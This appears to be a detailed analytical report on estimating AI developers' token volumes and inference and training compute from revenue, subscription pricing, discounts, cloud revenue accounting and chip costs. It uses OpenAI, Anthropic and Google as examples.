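Even if every provider defined a token the same way, an analyst could estimate usage by dividing revenue by the published price only if customers paid that price for what they used. But subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, large companies negotiate discounts, and free users pay nothing. When a cloud company resells a model, the developer may record only part of what the customer paid as revenue.

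One number can express most of these differences. Let v be the value, at list prices, of the tokens that customers use for each dollar of revenue the developer records. Then

tokens = v × revenue ÷ average list price.

The average list price already accounts for caching and the mix of models. Dividing revenue by this price assumes that v is one. If v is two, the estimate is half the true number of tokens, and if v is below one, it is too high.

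### Flat-rate plans

Until subscribers reach their plan's usage limit, an extra token costs them nothing. A developer therefore earns the same $200 a month from a subscriber who runs programming agents all night as from one who never uses the plan.

SemiAnalysis found that a $200 plan for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, can yield about $12,000 of usage at API prices, and a $200 Claude plan about $8,000 (Fireside Alpha, 2026, *SemiAnalysis Tokenomics*). According to Tom's Guide's *The math doesn't work*, the firm bought every paid tier from both companies, ran long programming tasks until it hit each weekly limit, and priced the tokens at API rates. For a customer who exhausts the Codex plan, v is 60, so an analyst who divided the $200 by the API list price would count only one-sixtieth of the tokens used.

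A customer who uses only a share u of the Codex allowance has

v = 60 × u.

When a subscriber uses 10% of the allowance, v is 6. It falls to 1 at about 1.7%, and subscribers who use less than that pay more per token than they would through the API.

Usage limits can change while the fee stays the same. The blogger Vonng estimated in March 2026 that a $200 plan could yield roughly $10,000 of usage. About three months later, after the end of a promotion that had doubled Codex limits, using up an account yielded only about $4,000. That is a third of SemiAnalysis's figure, perhaps because some tasks get more out of the same allowance than others. Limits can also rise. OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* page shows one Pro allowance going from five times that of the cheaper Plus plan to ten times. After such a change, heavy users could double their token use without adding to revenue.

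Some fixed fees include few or no tokens. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports that the self-service Enterprise plan costs $20 per seat per month, with usage charged separately at API rates. If an employee uses $30 of tokens in a month, the company pays $50, and dividing $50 by the token price overstates usage by two-thirds. Anthropic also charges $0.08 an hour for running agents on its own infrastructure, in addition to the charge for the tokens they use.

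### How much subscribers use

To estimate tokens from subscription revenue, an analyst needs the average v across all subscribers. No developer publishes this average, but figures exist for several kinds of user.

*Subscription vs API Key* (Vaughan, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that the average developer spends $6 a day and 90% spend less than $12. Over 21 working days, the average comes to $126. Someone with that usage on a $200 plan would have a v of about 0.6. Developers who pay by the token have a reason to economise, though, so subscribers may use more.

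Heavier users get much more for their money. Willison, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, calculated that his 30 days of programming with Claude Code and Codex, which he describes as moderately heavy use, would have cost $2,180 at API prices. The two subscriptions cost $200 in total, so v was about 11. In Vaughan's most extreme case, one person used 10 billion tokens in eight months on a plan that cost $800. Those tokens would have cost over $15,000 at API prices, so v was almost 19.

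Vaughan's token figures need care because they imply very different prices. He converts $12 a day to about 5 million tokens a week, which implies a price of at least $12 per million, while the extreme user's tokens cost about $1.50 per million. Caching probably accounts for much of the difference. At the lower price, $12 would buy 8 million tokens, so one day's spending would buy more than he estimates for a week.

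The average depends mostly on how many people come close to the limit. Suppose 15% of subscribers to a $200 Codex plan use $2,000 of tokens a month at list prices, a little less than Willison did. Suppose also that another share uses the full $12,000 and everyone else uses $125, about the average for Anthropic's developers.

| Subscribers who exhaust the plan | Average monthly usage at list prices | Average v | Share of all usage from those who exhaust the plan |
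|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $525 | 2.6 | 23% |
| 5% | $1,000 | 5.0 | 60% |
| 10% | $1,594 | 8.0 | 75% |

The typical subscriber uses $125 worth in all three cases, so asking typical subscribers about their usage would not help an analyst choose between the cases. A survey would have to reach enough of the heaviest users to count them accurately.

Break-even usage gives another rough estimate of v. Fireside Alpha reports that the $200 plans break even when customers use between 5.7% and 10% of the allowance. That would be $680 to $1,200 of usage on the Codex plan, or a v of 3.4 to 6, and a v of 2.3 to 4 on the Claude plan. These are reasonable guesses if the developer roughly covers its costs, but it may accept losses on subscriptions to attract customers, or make a comfortable profit because most subscribers use very little.

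Even at a moderate v, subscriptions would account for a large part of Anthropic's token volume. According to Sacra, subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 21% of revenue, compared with $26.3 billion from usage-based sales. If both groups have the same average list price and API customers pay it in full, subscribers use more than half of all paid tokens once their v exceeds 3.8. At a v of 5, they use 57%. Dividing Anthropic's total revenue by the average list price would then count only 55% of the paid tokens.

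These calculations apply the ratio from a $200 plan to every subscription. Anthropic also sells plans at $20 and $100, and the ratio may be quite different for people who pay $20 to ask a few questions a week.

### What cable television can teach

Cable companies also charge a monthly fee for a bundle that some customers use much more than others. *The Welfare Effects of Bundling in Multichannel Television Markets* (Crawford and Yurukoglu, 2012) estimated how much American households valued the channels in these bundles, although few households bought channels one at a time.

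Their method first uses ratings data to infer which channels households prefer, since a household that has paid for a bundle divides its time among the channels. The model then calculates how much a household would benefit from each bundle if it watched whatever it liked best. Comparing the prices, contents and sales of bundles in different places shows how much customers would pay for that benefit. Crawford and Yurukoglu added a model of how cable companies and channels bargain over fees. They estimated that requiring companies to sell channels individually would roughly double those fees, cancelling out consumers' gains from the extra choice.

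For an AI subscription, the equivalent of television ratings would be the number of tokens each subscriber uses. Crawford and Yurukoglu had usage data and estimated what that usage was worth, whereas a monitor would need to infer usage from what subscribers pay. Their model could not have determined how many hours anyone spent watching television without the ratings. It also relied on differences between local cable markets, while AI developers tend to sell the same few plans everywhere.

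A subscriber's choice of plan is still some evidence of usage. A person who chooses Anthropic's $200 plan over its $100 plan presumably expects to exceed the cheaper plan's limits at least some of the time. If developers published the number of subscribers on each plan, an analyst could set a lower bound on usage by the heaviest group. The bound would be rough because people often pay for more than they use.

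### Discounts and negotiated prices

For customers who pay by the token, the correction for a discount is simple. If d is the discount from the list price,

v = 1 ÷ (1 − d).

At a 30% discount, v is 1.43, and dividing revenue by the list price gives 70% of the true number of tokens. Discounts always make this estimate too low, because each dollar buys more tokens.

Discounts usually go to large customers, which provide most of Anthropic's revenue. Sacra reports that customers worth over $100,000 each accounted for 74% of it in the year to September 2026. If they all received 20% off, and everyone else paid list price, the average v would be

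0.74 ÷ 0.8 + 0.26 = 1.19.

With a 40% discount, v would be 1.49. The five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If those five received a 50% discount and no other customer received one, v would be 1.25. Discounts are therefore likely to cause a smaller error than subscriptions, unless developers give very large discounts to most of their big customers.

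A committed-volume discount gives a customer a lower price for promising to spend a certain amount. It can distort estimates of both the level and the growth of usage. Suppose a developer charges list price for the first $1 million of usage and takes 30% off the rest. A customer whose usage grows from $1 million to $10 million at list prices pays $7.3 million. Its token usage has grown tenfold, but the developer's revenue from it has grown only 7.3-fold.

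A spending commitment can also cause the opposite error. If a customer commits to pay $10 million but uses only $7 million of tokens, the developer may still earn the full amount, in which case v is 0.7. Sacra reports that Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of September. This is less than it earned in the third quarter, so committed spending does not seem to cover most of its sales.

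The reported $600 million effect of price reductions on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue measures how much prices changed between two quarters, not how large the company's discounts are. A customer who received a 40% discount in both quarters would add nothing to that figure.

### Recovering hidden discounts in the car market

Car buyers also negotiate discounts, but catalogues show only list prices. *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium with Unobserved Price Discrimination* (D'Haultfœuille, Durrmeyer and Février, 2019) develops a way to estimate these discounts without data on what anyone paid. It uses the list price of each new car model sold in France and the number sold to different groups of buyers, such as older people with high incomes.

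The method assumes that a seller chooses the most profitable price for each group, that a car costs the same to supply whoever buys it, and that at least one group pays the list price. It works as follows:

1. Estimate how strongly each group's purchases respond to price.
2. Calculate the profit per car that the seller would choose to make from each group. Groups that respond more strongly to price get a lower margin.
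3. Take the group that pays the list price and subtract its margin from that price. This gives the cost of the car.
4. Add the other groups' margins to the cost to get the prices they pay.

Suppose a car's list price is €20,000 and the seller makes €5,000 per car from the group that pays it, so the car costs the seller €15,000. If the most profitable margin for younger buyers is €3,000, they pay €18,000, a 10% discount. Estimating how buyers respond to price requires knowing the prices they paid, so the method starts with a guess at the discounts and repeats the calculation until the discounts it produces match the ones it assumed. D'Haultfœuille and colleagues found an average discount of 9.6%, varying widely between buyers and between cars, and report that this is consistent with other evidence on French transaction prices.

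Some of this would carry over to AI, since developers publish list prices and small API customers probably pay them. But the method also needs the number of units sold to each customer group, which for an AI developer means the number of tokens bought by, say, banks and software start-ups. An analyst who had those figures could add them up to get the total and wouldn't need the method.

The assumption about costs would also be less likely to hold. Serving a million tokens costs much less if most are cached or processed in batches, so a developer might offer a lower price because of lower costs rather than because the customer is more sensitive to price. The model also assumes that sellers set a price for each group, but a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year can negotiate its own contract.

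In a supplement, D'Haultfœuille and colleagues extend the method to groups that the researcher cannot observe. This case is closer to private enterprise contracts, but the researcher would still need total sales of each product. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) does not assume a formula for demand. It compares a period when everyone pays the same price with a later period when prices differ, to examine whether price discrimination could explain the change and who benefited. It also takes the price and quantity in each part of the market as inputs.

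Economists have found ways to work with missing prices, but the best-known methods use quantities. A sample of real contracts would be more useful for estimating the number of tokens, because it would show the discounts directly.

### Free users and advertising

Free use adds tokens without adding revenue, so no value of v can correct for it. If a share f of all tokens is unpaid,

total tokens = paid tokens ÷ (1 − f).

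If half of all tokens are unpaid, the total is twice the paid number.

The share probably varies a lot between developers. Fireside Alpha puts OpenAI's free users at 900 million. If each used an average of 10,000 tokens a day, they would use 270 trillion a month, slightly more than OpenAI's entire API processed in October 2025. The 10,000 figure is an assumption, but not an extreme one, because a chatbot typically processes the whole conversation again before each reply, and a few long conversations could easily use that many tokens. Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, describe OpenAI as having a relatively heavy inference cost from free users, while most of Anthropic's revenue comes from the API and businesses.

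Advertising brings in some money from free users, but the amount depends on how many advertisements they see and what advertisers pay. Sacra puts OpenAI's advertising revenue at $1 billion a year in August 2026, which is about 9 cents a month per person across 900 million people. If each person used 10,000 tokens a day, that would be about $0.31 per million tokens. An analyst who divided the advertising revenue by a list price of $1 per million would therefore count less than a third of the tokens. It is better to leave advertising revenue out and estimate free use from the number of users.

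Anthropic earns its revenue from metered usage and subscriptions and has no advertising tier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Its free users still use tokens but bring in no revenue, so there is no free-tier revenue that an analyst might divide by the wrong price.

### A developer's own use and Google's token totals

Developers also run models for themselves. Sacra describes a project in which about 950 Claude agents at Anthropic used 210 million tokens over 21 hours to search biological datasets. At $2 per million, the tokens would have cost a customer about $420, but Anthropic earned nothing from them.

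Ordinary use by staff doesn't show up in revenue, but it is probably small compared with sales. Rijo gives Anthropic's headcount as about 5,300. If each employee used 5 billion tokens a month, as SemiAnalysis's staff roughly do, they would use about 27 trillion a month in total. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would buy about 2.8 quadrillion tokens a month at $2 per million, so staff would add about 1%. Automated research, which doesn't show up in revenue either, could add far more. Developers can run thousands of agents without hiring anyone, and some training methods have a model write very large numbers of practice answers.

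Google's figures show the reverse problem, a token count that includes much use with no matching revenue. About three-quarters of the 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month that Google reported in June 2026 came from outside its APIs. If Google also disclosed API revenue of $1.6 billion a month, dividing it by the 820 trillion API tokens would give an effective price of $1.95 per million tokens. Dividing it by all 3.2 quadrillion tokens would give $0.50. An analyst who applied the $0.50 to a competitor's API revenue would overstate the competitor's tokens almost fourfold.

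The API figure may have a similar problem. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration* that a significant part of the nearly 32 billion tokens a minute comes from Google's own Search and Workspace products, but gives no breakdown or direct evidence. Google also reports a much larger total for all its products, which suggests that the API figure leaves out most of Google's own use. Still, if even a third of the API traffic were internal, paying customers would account for only about 21 billion tokens a minute. Anyone using the series as an anchor should first check whether it includes Google's own requests.

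### Gross and net revenue

Businesses often buy AI models through a cloud company they already use. The developer can count the customer's full payment as revenue (gross revenue) or only its own share (net revenue). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) quotes the accounting professor Francine McKenna, who says the choice depends on whether the developer is the principal or the agent in the sale. The principal controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product. McKenna adds that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

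Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud companies as revenue. On Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models, Amazon bills the customer, but Anthropic is the official seller and records the whole amount, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Amazon receives a fee for the computing infrastructure and a share of the revenue. Patience (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* that Anthropic lists the cloud companies' share as a sales and marketing cost.

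OpenAI has counted only its share of certain partner sales. According to the news site Semafor, OpenAI records about 20 cents when a customer buys $1 of tokens through a cloud partner. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* attributes the 20% to sales through Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, but it reports revenue without subtracting that payment, so direct sales need no correction.

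If a developer counts a share k of each partner sale, then for those sales

v = 1 ÷ k.

If OpenAI records 20 cents of each dollar that Azure's customers spend on its models, v is 5. Dividing that recorded revenue by the list price would give only a fifth of the tokens those customers used.

The same correction would be wrong for Anthropic, which already counts its marketplace sales in full. Strauss and O'Reilly, citing its amended filing, report that 44% of its revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For these sales, v is one if customers pay list price, and multiplying them by five would inflate the total estimate 2.8-fold. The filing does not split the 44% between the three cloud companies or give the amount Anthropic pays them. Axios reports, from a source familiar with the company's finances, that switching to net revenue would reduce Anthropic's total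 by about 6–10%. If 44% of sales went through marketplaces at the time, the cloud companies were keeping roughly 14–23% of those sales.

The difference between the two methods led several outlets to report wrongly in September 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $70 billion. Mills (2026) later explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the figure came from information given to investors who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic. It included partner sales in full. OpenAI's usual method gave a figure of $50 billion.

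Earlier that month, Axios had reported that OpenAI was on track to exceed $40 billion. Revenue had risen by about 25% since that report if OpenAI's usual method is used for both figures. Comparing the $40 billion directly with the $70 billion would give an increase of 75% within weeks.

The $20 billion difference also gives a rough estimate of partner sales. If OpenAI recorded 20 cents of every dollar customers spent through partners, the difference is the other 80 cents, so customers were spending about $25 billion a year through partners and OpenAI was recording $5 billion of it. Semafor had earlier put the gap at up to $8 billion a year, which implies up to $10 billion of partner sales by the same calculation. Both estimates depend on the 20-cent share, and Semafor notes that the percentages vary between partnerships.

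Patience advises anyone evaluating Anthropic's share offering to use net revenue, which is closer to what the company keeps. Gross revenue is better for estimating tokens because it is what customers paid for them. The $70 billion figure would therefore have been a better starting point than the $50 billion figure, even though it was misleading as a measure of OpenAI's revenue. At the same price per token, $50 billion implies 29% fewer tokens than $70 billion.

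A monitor interested in computing capacity would also need to know who runs the models. Microsoft runs the OpenAI models it sells on Azure, so those tokens count towards the use of OpenAI's models but not towards the load on OpenAI's own contracted capacity. Anyone adding up revenue across the industry also has to avoid counting a sale twice, since part of a customer's payment can appear in both Anthropic's accounts and Amazon's.

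### Combined bounds for a hypothetical developer

Suppose a developer records $1 billion of revenue a month: $600 million from direct API sales, $200 million from subscriptions and $200 million from cloud marketplaces. An analyst knows this split and the average list price of the tokens, which is $2 per million. Dividing total revenue by this price gives 500 trillion tokens a month.

The analyst does not know how large the discounts are, how much subscribers use, how the developer counts marketplace sales, or how many tokens are unpaid. The table gives illustrative limits for each, using the figures above where possible.

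| Source of tokens | Low assumption | Tokens | High assumption | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API sales | Everyone pays list price | 300 trillion | Average discount of 30% | 429 trillion |
| Subscriptions | v = 0.6 | 60 trillion | v = 8 | 800 trillion |
| Cloud marketplaces | Full sale counted, no discount | 100 trillion | 20% of sale counted, 30% discount | 714 trillion |
| **All paid use** | | **460 trillion** | | **1,943 trillion** |
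| Free and internal use | 10% of all tokens | 51 trillion | 50% of all tokens | 1,943 trillion |
| **All use** | | **511 trillion** | | **3,886 trillion** |

The upper limit for all use is 7.6 times the lower one. Light use of subscriptions makes the simple estimate of 500 trillion too high, but every other factor makes it too low, so it is below even the lower limit. The upper limit requires every assumption to be at its extreme at once, which is unlikely. But without data on how the unknowns vary together, the analyst has no good basis for choosing a narrower range.

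Uncertainty about caching and the mix of models would widen the range further. If the average list price could be anywhere from $1.15 to $2.50 per million tokens, as in the earlier example of agents using Opus 4.7, the limits become about 410 trillion and 6.8 quadrillion tokens.

Some of the unknowns are much easier to resolve than others. Developers normally explain in their accounts how they count marketplace sales. If this developer counts them in full, the upper limit for paid use falls from 1,943 trillion tokens to 1,371 trillion. If it also disclosed that subscribers used 300 trillion tokens, paid use would have to be between 700 trillion and 871 trillion, a range narrow enough for most purposes. Total use could still be anywhere from 778 trillion to 1,743 trillion, because more detail about revenue would not show how many tokens the developer gave away or used itself.

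## From tokens and spending to inference and training compute

An analyst can estimate a developer's inference compute by multiplying the number of tokens it processes by the chip time each token takes. The analyst can also start from the developer's spending on computing power, but then needs to know what the developer pays for chip time and how much of that time goes to serving users. Training compute is harder to estimate because a developer can spend billions of dollars on a model before the model earns anything.

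### From tokens to chip-hours

The calculation from tokens is

chip-hours = tokens × operations per token ÷ (a chip's peak operations per hour × utilisation).

A language model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10²³ operations to process a trillion tokens. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. The trillion tokens would take about 187,000 chip-hours at 30% utilisation and about 562,000 at 10%.

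Utilisation tends to be low when a model generates output, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. The model generates output one step at a time, and at each step the chip has to read the model's parameters and its stored results for the conversation so far. FutureSearch cites reports that H100s generating text for OpenAI run at 10–20% of their peak speed. A model can process many input tokens at once, which uses the chip more fully, and cached input needs very little arithmetic. An analyst who assigns the same amount of compute to every token will therefore overstate the compute that agents use, since most of their tokens are cached.

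Because memory is the constraint, FutureSearch estimated chip time per token without counting operations. It used a leaked description of how OpenAI ran the original GPT-4 on groups of 128 A100s, the chip that preceded the H100. For an average request with 2,200 input tokens, the stored results take up about 10 gigabytes, which the system could read in about 0.0006 seconds. Reading the model's parameters takes longer, but about 810 requests share each read, so it adds only 0.00002 seconds per token. This works out to 12.6 tokens a second per chip, or about 22 A100-hours per million output tokens. FutureSearch then raised the estimate to 28 A100-hours, mostly because real systems do not batch requests perfectly.

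It applied that figure to its estimate of 530 billion output tokens in June 2024, which it had worked out from revenue:

1. GPT-4o generated 371 billion of the tokens. It needed 82.5% less compute than the original GPT-4, or 4.9 A100-hours per million tokens.
2. GPT-4 Turbo generated the other 159 billion. It needed 65% less, or 9.8 A100-hours per million.
3. Together they took about 3.4 million A100-hours.
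4. Dividing by the 720 hours in the month gives about 4,700 chips running constantly.
5. Dividing by 38%, the share of rented chip time that OpenAI used, gives about 12,300 chips.

At $1.30 an hour, with a reduction for work done on the more efficient H100s, the chips cost $10.2 million for the month.

### How the assumptions change the chip count

The 38% is the share of time the chips are busy, not how close they come to their peak speed. FutureSearch assumed that OpenAI rented enough chips to serve twice the average traffic, plus another third for three months of growth. It based the factor of two on a threefold difference between the busiest and quietest times of day. But traffic that rises and falls evenly between one and three averages two, so its peak is 1.5 times the average. Utilisation would then be 50%, and OpenAI would need 9,400 chips.

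The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | A100s needed |
|---|---|
| No change | 12,300 |
| Peak traffic is 1.5 times the average | 9,400 |
| GPT-4o handles all traffic | 9,500 |
| GPT-4 Turbo handles all traffic | 19,000 |
| Processing input also takes time | 16,200 |
| API revenue, and so the number of tokens, is twice as high | 24,700 |
| The original GPT-4 generates 60 tokens a second per chip | 2,000 |

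FutureSearch treated the time to process input as negligible. But if the newer models needed proportionally fewer operations than GPT-4, processing 4.7 trillion input tokens would take about 6 × 10²³ operations. An A100 can perform about 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so at 50% utilisation, processing the input would add about 1.1 million A100-hours, nearly a third of the original total.

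The last row has the largest effect. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimate of about 60 tokens a second per A100, nearly five times FutureSearch's theoretical figure. FutureSearch lowered its own chip time by only 15% in response, because SemiAnalysis had not made its utilisation assumptions clear. SemiAnalysis warned that less generous assumptions would more than double its cost per token, which would bring the count to over 4,000 chips.

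Part of the gap may come from an error in FutureSearch's calculation. The leaked design splits GPT-4 across 16 groups of eight chips. FutureSearch uses the memory speed of one group but divides the output by all 128 chips, as if 15 groups sat idle while one worked. Operators normally give the groups different requests so they can all work at once, which would make output per chip several times higher.

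Evidence about OpenAI's actual chips points in the opposite direction. FutureSearch cites a report in The Information that Microsoft had set aside 350,000 chips for OpenAI's inference, apparently including 60,000 for the API and other uses outside ChatGPT. That is almost five times FutureSearch's estimate. At $1.30 an hour, 60,000 chips would cost $56 million a month, more than the $41.3 million FutureSearch thought the API earned. Either the API was larger than FutureSearch thought or Microsoft had set aside much more capacity than OpenAI was using.

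Even a good estimate of chip time per token goes out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the industry's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of its chips grew only 2.6-fold. An analyst who converted this year's tokens using last year's chip time per token would overestimate the compute needed by about 77%.

### From spending to chips

The calculation from spending does not require any knowledge of the models:

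average number of chips = spending ÷ (price per chip-hour × hours in the period).

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses this method for several developers. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its peak 8-bit speed relative to an H100. Epoch estimates that at the end of 2024 Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year and paying $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour. Dividing the spending by $1.95 and by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 209,000 H100-equivalents.

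OpenAI provides a test of the method because it has disclosed how much electrical power its chips use. Epoch AI converted the power figures to a number of chips, using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling and the power each type draws. It separately converted OpenAI's reported cloud spending, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, to a number of chips.

| OpenAI's capacity in H100-equivalents | From spending | From power |
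|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) | 1.74 million (1.24–2.17 million) |

The ranges are 90% intervals. The estimates for 2025 differ by only 6%, but the spending estimate for 2024 is about a third higher than the power estimate. Annual spending covers a whole year, while Epoch wanted the capacity on the year's last day, so for a company growing this quickly, the result depends on how spending rose within the year.

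The two kinds of evidence agree less well for Anthropic. Its reported cloud spending in 2025 was $6.8 billion, or 42% of OpenAI's, but an OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less by using Amazon's and Google's chips. The memo may also be wrong, since OpenAI was describing a competitor.

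The price of computing power can differ more between buyers than between Nvidia chips. In an August 2025 survey of three-year rentals, an H100 cost $1.30 an hour and the much faster GB200 cost $3.30, or about $1.30 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI thinks Google DeepMind's cost could be under $1 per H100-equivalent hour, because it mostly uses Google's own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. A dollar of reported compute spending can therefore buy considerably more computing power at one developer than at another.

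The method also leaves out chips that someone else pays for. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers could be up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's fleet. The method gives total capacity, so an analyst who wants inference alone has to subtract the capacity used for research and training.

### The accounts for GPT-5

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates how much OpenAI spent on inference while GPT-5 was its main model, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. The estimate covers all of OpenAI's products because the company does not publish accounts for each model. It puts revenue at about $6 billion and inference compute at about $4 billion, for a gross margin of around 30% (90% interval 25–45%).

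At $1.30–1.60 per H100-equivalent hour, $4 billion would rent between 820,000 and 1 million H100-equivalents for the 127 days. That is about half of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of the year. This share is plausible, since Epoch thinks research used the other half.

Sevilla and colleagues began with OpenAI's reported gross margin of 33% on 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion, which implies $8.8 billion of inference spending. The GPT-5 period produced 47% of the year's revenue, so they assigned it 47% of the inference spending, or $4.1 billion, and added $0.2 billion for other equipment. This calculation assumes that compute was proportional to revenue throughout the year, so the $6 billion and $4 billion figures are not evidence that compute follows revenue.

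Free users accounted for 40–50% of OpenAI's inference spending, so even a perfect estimate of the compute used to produce the tokens that customers paid for would miss almost half of the company's inference compute.

The ratio between compute and revenue also changes over time. FutureSearch cites figures for OpenAI's "compute margin", the share of revenue left after paying for the compute that serves paying users. This margin was roughly 35% in January 2024, 52% by December 2024 and close to 70% in October 2025. Compute spending per dollar of revenue therefore fell from about 65 cents to about 30 cents. Applying the January 2024 ratio to October 2025 revenue would give an estimate more than twice the true spending.

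Anthropic's ratio seems to have changed even more. Based on press reports, Epoch AI divides Anthropic's 2025 compute spending into $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference, which was 60% of that year's revenue. In the first half of 2026, serving customers cost $2.4 billion, or 15% of revenue, according to the figure Kahn took from Anthropic's filing. The two figures may not cover exactly the same costs, but applying the 60% ratio to the first half of 2026 would give an inference cost of $9.8 billion, more than Anthropic's entire compute bill for those six months.

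### Anthropic's revenue and compute costs in 2026

Anthropic's filing gives a more direct test, because it reports revenue and compute costs separately. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense and revenue of $16.286 billion for the same six months. Strauss and O'Reilly report that revenue rose by 144% and compute costs by 64% in the second quarter, so each quarter's figures can be calculated from the six-month totals. For the third quarter, TMTPost (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reports compute costs of $9.9 billion, and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports revenue of $16.95 billion.

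| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

If compute costs had grown as fast as revenue in the second quarter, they would have reached $8.3 billion, almost 50% more than Anthropic spent. In the third quarter, revenue rose by 47% and compute costs by 77%, so the same assumption would give $8.2 billion, which is 18% too low.

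The longer trend is no steadier. Third-quarter revenue was 12 times its level a year earlier, while compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year from $433 million in 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). Both rose, so revenue indicates the direction of change in compute spending, but it is a poor guide to the amount.

Part of the third-quarter increase came from the high price of short-term compute, on which Anthropic spent $5 billion. Suppose the short-term price was m times the long-term price, and Anthropic paid the long-term price for the remaining $4.9 billion and for everything in the second quarter. The amount of compute then grew by a factor of

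(4.9 + 5 ÷ m) ÷ 5.6.

If the prices were equal, compute grew by about 78%. If short-term compute cost 1.5 times as much, total compute grew by about 48%, almost exactly as fast as revenue. If it cost twice as much, total compute grew by a third. Anthropic has not disclosed the difference in price, so whether its physical compute grew faster or slower than its revenue cannot be determined from its accounts.

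Accounting changes will make future comparisons harder. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that Anthropic used to buy mostly cloud services and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It now leases more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Accounting rules treat these leases more like investments, so the same chips could produce a different quarterly expense depending on how Anthropic obtained them.

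### A forecast of Anthropic's profit

SemiAnalysis estimated Anthropic's finances before the company published them. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026), published in July at the start of the quarter, described a model that builds up revenue and costs by product, price tier and type of customer. It forecast a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion, but Nolan reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

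Whether the forecast was wrong depends on which costs count.

| Measure of third-quarter profit | Result |
|---|---|
| Operating result | Loss of $0.57 billion |
| Excluding a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations | Profit of $1.4 billion |
| Also excluding stock-based pay | Profit of $2.5 billion |
| Net result, including the rising value of convertible notes | Loss of $23.3 billion |

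The donation charge was non-cash and had little to do with running models, so a forecaster could reasonably have excluded it. Without it, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 15% implies a profit of $2.5 billion, well above the forecast's minimum of $1 billion. A reader who takes "profit" to mean ordinary operating profit, however, would say that SemiAnalysis got even the sign wrong.

DeLong (2026), an economist, tried to reconstruct the forecast's reasoning in a post with the same title. He assumes Anthropic has revenue of $11–12 billion in the quarter and a 10% operating margin, which gives a profit of $1.1–1.2 billion. He cites SemiAnalysis's view that newer chips produce 17 to 30 times as many tokens a second as H100s but cost only about 70% more. Actual revenue was over 40% higher than his range. Without the donation charge, the operating margin was about 8.5%, so his profit estimate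 was close even though his revenue estimate was far too low.

A profit forecast is therefore a weak test of a compute estimate. A 10% error in Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill would change the forecast profit by about $1 billion, which is as much as the entire forecast. A forecaster can also overestimate both revenue and compute and still get the profit right.

Projections of Anthropic's own results have had the same problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported a projected second-quarter operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion. Actual revenue was 6% higher and profit 74% higher. Almost two-thirds of the extra revenue became profit, as one would expect when a company has already committed to most of its compute.

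### Why training compute is harder to infer

Token revenue has at least some physical connection to inference, because a model has to run before the customer pays. Training has no such connection to current sales, since a developer can keep earning money from an old model after it stops training new ones.

A developer can spend more on training than it earns in revenue, because investors can fund the difference. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, and Epoch AI later put the figure at $19 billion. Both estimates exceed OpenAI's revenue of $13.1 billion. According to Nolan, Anthropic had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and credit at the end of September 2026, more than four times its revenue for the first nine months of the year.

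A developer's total compute spending limits what it can have trained with that money, but the limit is far above any likely figure. Part of the spending goes to inference, and much of the rest goes to experiments, generating synthetic training data and training models that the developer never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' total research compute with the cost of the final runs that produced their released models.

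| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
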